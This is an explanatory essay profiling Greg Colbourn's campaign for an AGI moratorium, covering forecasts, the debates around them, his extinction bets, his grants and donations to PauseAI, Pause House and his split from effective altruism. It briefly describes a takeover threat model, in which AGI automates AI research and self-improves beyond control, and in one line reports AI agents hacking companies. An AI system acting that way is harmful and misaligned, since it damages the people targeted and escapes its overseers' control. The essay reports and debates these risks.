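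Other critics of a moratorium worry about compute overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a halt, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. Colbourn replied that nobody would lift strict limits all at once after agreeing on a safe way forward. His reply addresses an orderly restart but not a collapse of the agreement, when a sudden leap would be most likely.

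Enforcement gets harder for the same reason. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, and algorithms improve at Colbourn's 2.5-fold rate, the cost of training a given model falls about 3.7-fold a year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $2,000 in ten years. To keep AGI out of reach for long, governments would have to restrict hardware and research as well as large data centres, and critics fear this would require a global police state.

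Colbourn agreed that hardware and research would need controls, but thought a taboo could make much of the enforcement unnecessary. He argued that preventing human reproductive cloning doesn't require a police state because people find it abhorrent. He also pointed to international monitoring of uranium, comparing chips to uranium and large clusters of chips to enriched uranium. Robi Rahman, a commenter who thought the post made some good points, said the cloning comparison was totally wrong. Few people gain much from cloning, but after 40 years of hardware improvements, anyone might hope to get rich by training an AGI on a gaming laptop. Colbourn answered that nobody would get rich, because they would lose control of the AGI first. But that would deter only people who believed it, and if a laptop were sufficient, one person who didn't believe it could train an AGI. Colbourn had a better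 reply to Leong, who doubted that a taboo could form within a few years. He said that if AGI is close, governments need to regulate only the leading companies and the largest data centres for now.

Issa Rice agreed with most of the essay but thought campaigners were not being honest with the public about who would lose out from a pause. Colbourn had compared building AGI to driving through red lights to reach a holiday a few minutes earlier. Rice replied that the people who waited might never reach the holiday. If safe AGI took a very long time to develop, Rice argued, everyone now alive would die of old age first, and many might prefer a 10% chance of utopia in their lifetimes to near-certain death. Another commenter, titotal, objected that the outcome would probably fall somewhere between extinction and utopia.

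Colbourn suggested stopping for "a few years or a decade" and said that ageing was already basically solved, or would be within about ten years. The suggested length is hard to reconcile with a stop that has no end date, and the argument depends heavily on the claim about ageing. By Rice's reasoning, people who care only about their own survival should prefer a stop if they are more likely to see a cure for ageing without AGI than to survive AGI. At Colbourn's 90% risk, the chance of a cure would only have to be above 10%. But Colbourn said the argument held even for risks of 1% to 10%, and then a cure would have to be 90% to 99% certain. The case for stopping is much easier to make for people who also care about later generations.

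Governments have moved towards controlling frontier AI since 2023, but they have not halted its development. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). That month, sponsors introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), but it has not become law.

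### "10% is this year"

When Colbourn reissued his 2022 argument on 5 January 2026, he announced that the 10% year had come. He took the figure from a website that combined several forecasts into an 80% range for AGI's arrival. The range began in 2027, leaving about a 10% chance that AGI would come sooner. Another forecast suggested 2027 as the 10% year, but he thought the difference hardly mattered in an emergency.

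One of the questions behind the forecasts, on the site Metaculus, counted a system as "weak AGI" if it could pass a form of the Turing test, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on the maths section of an American school exam, and finish the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited play. A commenter called fergusq argued that, apart from the Turing test, these are narrow tasks, and that a system that could do them all would not have to be dangerous, or even general.

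Colbourn accepted that he had left out a step, and added to the post that AGI would automate AI research and rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence, which would be the lethal system. He also argued that the question required a single system to do all four tasks, so the system would have to be general. But fergusq replied that a company could train one existing model on exactly those tasks, and that the model might be no better at anything else. Colbourn conceded this, though he noted that nobody seemed to be doing it.

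He then proposed a better test, whether an AI can do AI research as well as the best employees of the leading companies. But he thought that by the time anyone could confirm this, it might be too late to stop. fergusq thought forecasters should predict automated research directly and define it by significant, measurable breakthroughs. That would at least have forecast what Colbourn was worried about, whereas his 10% was for a different kind of system from the one he warned about.

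With less than four weeks of 2026 left, AI does not appear to have passed Colbourn's test. This is only weak evidence against his forecast, which gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving. The step he added to his argument in January now looks stronger. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated in a November report that Anthropic's progress on a capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

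The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the report could mean that AI was less than a year from improving itself without human help. He called this a naive extrapolation and acknowledged that the estimates might be wrong or that bottlenecks might appear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that such extrapolations are misleading. At an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies' figures are the better guide, Colbourn's warning was early. He had wanted a treaty banning superintelligence in place before the 10% year, and 2026 is ending without one.

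## What Colbourn did: grants, donations, a bet and Pause House

Colbourn started acting on his argument before he had published it in full. Between 2023 and 2025 he offered campaigners free places at CEEALAR, donated and bet his own money, handed the charity to a new director, and opened a second house in Blackpool for people who want AI development to stop.

### Grants for campaigners

In July 2023 CEEALAR invited people working towards a global moratorium to apply for free accommodation, food and a stipend. Colbourn wrote the invitation for people who feared AGI but could not afford to work on the problem. They could organise petitions, protests or advertising, draft policies such as caps on the size of training runs, or raise money for others doing this work.

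Charity law limited what they could do. In England and Wales a charity cannot exist for a political purpose, such as changing the law. It can campaign for a change in the law to further its charitable purposes, but it must not support a political party. CEEALAR's objects include any other purpose that the law recognises as charitable, and Colbourn reasoned that preventing human extinction would count as saving lives. He told applicants not to single out parties or politicians for criticism or be needlessly provocative, and offered climate charities as a model. Anyone organising a protest should hold participants to a code of conduct. CEEALAR could withdraw support from grantees whose work fell outside its objects or who put its reputation at risk.

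The invitation had little visible effect. One person working on a moratorium had stayed at CEEALAR before Colbourn wrote it, but none of the three successes from October 2023 that the charity advertised to donors came from campaigning. The invitation widened CEEALAR's intake slightly without excluding anyone, since the charity still accepted applications for any kind of EA work.

### A funding circle

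In January 2024 Colbourn looked for other donors. Since the previous spring he had given more than $150,000 to people and projects trying to slow AI down, many of them too new to have a formal organisation, and he said he felt isolated. He wanted four to six people who would each commit about $100,000 over the year. They would talk once a month and then donate separately, perhaps after comparing estimates of how much good each further $10,000 would do at each project. Comparing estimates helps to avoid "donor chicken", in which every donor holds back, hoping someone else will pay.

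A full circle would have raised $400,000 to $600,000 in a year, roughly what PauseAI Global operated on for its first three years. Little probably came of the plan. A reader later asked whether Colbourn had gone ahead with it and got no answer. By November he was again giving alone and urging other wealthy people to do the same.

### Betting on extinction

The bet began in April 2024 with a comment under Colbourn's 2023 essay. Vasco Grilo, an effective altruist who had donated mostly to AI safety but had come to prefer animal welfare, calculated when Colbourn should expect extinction. He assumed that Colbourn saw a 75% chance of AGI within five years, spread evenly over that time. With a 90% chance of doom if AGI arrived, the risk of extinction would reach 50% after about 3.7 years (0.5 × 5 ÷ 0.75 ÷ 0.9), close to the end of 2027.

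Grilo proposed to pay Colbourn $10,000 immediately. If humanity survived to the end of 2027, Colbourn would pay back $19,000, adjusted for inflation. Grilo had to pay first because Colbourn couldn't collect his winnings after extinction. Ignoring interest, Colbourn would gain on average if the probability of extinction by the deadline was above about 47%. At 50%, his average gain would be $500. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, so he expected to make nearly $9,000.

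The bet's design came from the economist Bryan Caplan. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes how Caplan paid $100 in 2017 to Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky will owe him $200 plus inflation if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

The final terms were slightly worse for Colbourn. Grilo sent €10,000 directly to PauseAI (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024. The money would go to Grilo or to an organisation he chooses, currently the animal charity The Humane League. Colbourn now needed a 50% chance of extinction to break even. Grilo expected shares to return 5% a year above inflation, so the bet would beat investing the money if he could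 expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment. The agreement is informal and depends largely on Colbourn's reputation.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Colbourn could take out a loan instead. Colbourn wouldn't repay a loan after extinction either, so it would work as a similar bet at a much lower interest rate. Doubling €10,000 over the term of the bet amounts to interest of about 21% a year above inflation. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought Colbourn could borrow the same sum, donate it and repay about €15,000.

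Colbourn answered that the loans available to him were expensive too, but that the symbolism was a big part of the point. He wanted to show how serious he was, and to challenge people who dismissed the risk to stake money on their view. He also thought PauseAI could do far more with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028.

One commenter objected to this reasoning because if people accept bad odds for the publicity, others can no longer tell from a bet what they believe. The criticism applies here. In January 2024 Colbourn had put the overall chance of doom at about 50% by 2030, because he thought there was a decent chance of a stop, and that implies less than 50% by the end of 2027. Grilo also understood that Colbourn expected to lose a little. The bet is good evidence that Colbourn was worried and willing to pay for attention, but it doesn't show exactly what he forecast. He had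 also accepted an earlier deadline than he wanted so that the bet would happen. If he has to pay in January 2028, his five-year forecast for AGI will still have nine months left.

Colbourn had trouble finding people to bet against. For nearly a year before Grilo's offer, he advertised a similar bet on X for up to $250,000 and found one taker, for about $30. Several effective altruists came forward after the bet with Grilo, but Colbourn preferred to bet against someone who thought the whole danger was nonsense. He eventually found one in Caplan, whom he had failed to interest in 2024. Caplan (2026) reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500 plus inflation if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. This bet is small, though Colbourn had said in 2024 that a bet needed to be large to have much impact.

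### $180,000 for PauseAI

In November 2024 Colbourn announced that he had donated $180,000 to PauseAI Global and PauseAI US. Joep Meindertsma had started PauseAI in May 2023 as a network of volunteers who protest, lobby politicians and try to inform the public. Their main goal is a treaty that would halt frontier AI development worldwide until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes a shortcut through the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so if any one of these companies stopped, the whole industry would have to stop too.

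By September 2025 PauseAI had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. It had won a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and was hiring for four paid posts. That month it dropped the word "temporary" from its call for a pause, because some readers took it to mean that the safety problems would soon be solved. This brought its wording closer to the open-ended stop that Colbourn wanted.

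PauseAI became much better known in 2026. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings about human extinction. The group's first protest, in 2023, had two people. Signing up takes little effort, so turnout at protests is a better measure of active support. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that about 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally on 21 November.

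Colbourn's donations were large for organisations this small. When he gave $90,000 to PauseAI US in 2024, the group had only enough money to last until the end of the year and was asking for $150,000 to continue until mid-2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had turned down CEEALAR a year earlier, had given it nothing in its main round of grants. Most of the budget paid for three staff. One of them, Felix De Simone, had moved to Washington in August and spoken to 16 congressional offices, many of which had not heard of the risk that people might lose control of AI. He planned to approach more than 50 others in the next six months. Colbourn gave the other half of his donation, also $90,000, to PauseAI Global. That was at least 15% of the money the organisation ran on between 2023 and mid-2026, which totalled less than $600,000.

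PauseAI US, one of the recipients, wanted a treaty but expected to do most of its good without one, by changing what the public and politicians consider reasonable so that milder safety laws could pass. Colbourn, by contrast, wrote that the campaign's outright success was "pretty much the only way" humanity would survive the next five to ten years. One reader of PauseAI US's appeal worried that public campaigning would turn AI into a partisan issue, and the group replied that it worked with both parties.

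That sentence drew most of the disagreement. One commenter rejected both PauseAI and the beliefs behind it, but praised Colbourn for taking his beliefs seriously and for giving on a scale that had become rare among effective altruists. Another thought that campaigning for a pause was probably the most neglected kind of AI safety work, but pointed out that humanity might also survive by luck, and wanted more of every approach. Colbourn conceded that he had been "too hyperbolic for the EA Forum". He still gave his claim about an 80% chance of being true, and attributed the remaining 20% to longer timelines or to luck that nobody could influence.

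### A new director for CEEALAR

In 2025 Colbourn stepped down as CEEALAR's executive director, a post he had held since 2018, to work on stopping AGI. He wanted a successor who was passionate about CEEALAR and could develop it further, possibly by opening similar places elsewhere. He did not ask for someone who shared his views on a moratorium.

The trustees made the job full-time and paid, and appointed Attila Ujvari. He had led healthcare and personnel teams in the US Army and later worked in operations, product management and start-up mentoring. CEEALAR asked him to improve its finances and systems, find new funders, and turn the residency into an "impact incubator" for projects in effective altruism and AI safety. Its announced plans did not include campaigning for a pause. As chair of the trustees, Colbourn kept a say in the charity's direction.

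### Pause House

On 13 October 2025 he announced a new residence next door to CEEALAR for people campaigning to stop AGI. In *Pause House, Blackpool*, Colbourn (2025) offered free accommodation and vegan food, plus £50 a week for those who needed it. In return, residents had to spend at least 20 hours a week campaigning for a pause or raising public awareness. He asked anyone with an income to pay about £20 a day, which he described as roughly cost price. The house has 12 bedrooms, a meeting room, and a large shared space for work and events.

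Pause House would cost £87,600 a year for twelve residents at £20 a day, plus £31,200 if all of them took the stipend. Before stipends, that is around £600 a month per person, about the same as CEEALAR's cost in 2023.

Colbourn also published a long list of things residents could do. They could join existing campaigns, arrange briefings for politicians, journalists, unions and places of worship, make short videos, or raise money for PauseAI. They could also hand out flyers on Blackpool's promenade and hold regular local meetings. Most of this work needs no technical training, which sets it apart from the research and career changes CEEALAR has mainly supported.

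There is little evidence yet of what Pause House residents have achieved. One person who had apparently stayed there called it great and said the EA Hotel next door helped "massively" because the two houses shared facilities and experience. In 2026 Colbourn was still recommending Pause House to people who wanted to do more about AI risk. He did not explain in the announcement why he had set it up separately from CEEALAR, which had offered board and a stipend for the same kind of work two years earlier.

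### Leaving effective altruism

Colbourn no longer calls himself an effective altruist. His profile on X now reads "Ex-EA (left over EA's anti-Pause, pro-Anthropic stance)". He mentioned this on the EA Forum after a critic cited his support for Stop AI, a protest group that has barricaded OpenAI's offices, as evidence that the group was linked to effective altruism.

Colbourn defended Stop AI, saying it was clearly committed to non-violence because it had expelled a member who started talking about violence. Another commenter believed the man had resigned, and Colbourn pointed to the group's announcement. An expulsion is good evidence of the group's policy, but it also means that at least one member was willing to talk about breaking it.

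Colbourn's main quarrel with effective altruism is over Anthropic, which has close ties to the movement. He thinks the company is now leading a race that could kill everyone, and considers it far worse than FTX. He has urged its employees to resign publicly and its shareholders to sell, and he believes that owning shares in it has corrupted the movement's judgement.

Some of this suspicion had surfaced in 2024, in comments on the appeal from PauseAI US. Commenters noted that Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. One said Tallinn left grant decisions to others because of this conflict of interest, and another doubted that this was his reason. Nobody produced evidence that the investments had affected the fund's decision on PauseAI US. Colbourn had called Tallinn's new priorities "great" in January 2024.

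Colbourn's complaint that AI safety funders neglect campaigns for a pause is better supported. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, also judged grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, though Gates once founded such a group and so is not neutral. "Anti-Pause" is too sweeping a description of the whole movement. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, spent six years organising effective altruists at Harvard, and some of the warmest praise for Colbourn's donations came from people on the EA Forum.

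Many effective altruists disagree with Colbourn, for different reasons. Some, like Hubinger, share much of his pessimism but reject his remedy. One reader of Colbourn's January 2026 post doubted the danger itself, and put the chance of AGI that year and the chance of doom if it arrived at no more than 10% each. Colbourn suspected that people with such views were protecting themselves from a frightening conclusion, mostly without noticing. A commenter replied that nobody could prove they were free of a hidden bias, but that it was unfair to assume they had one.
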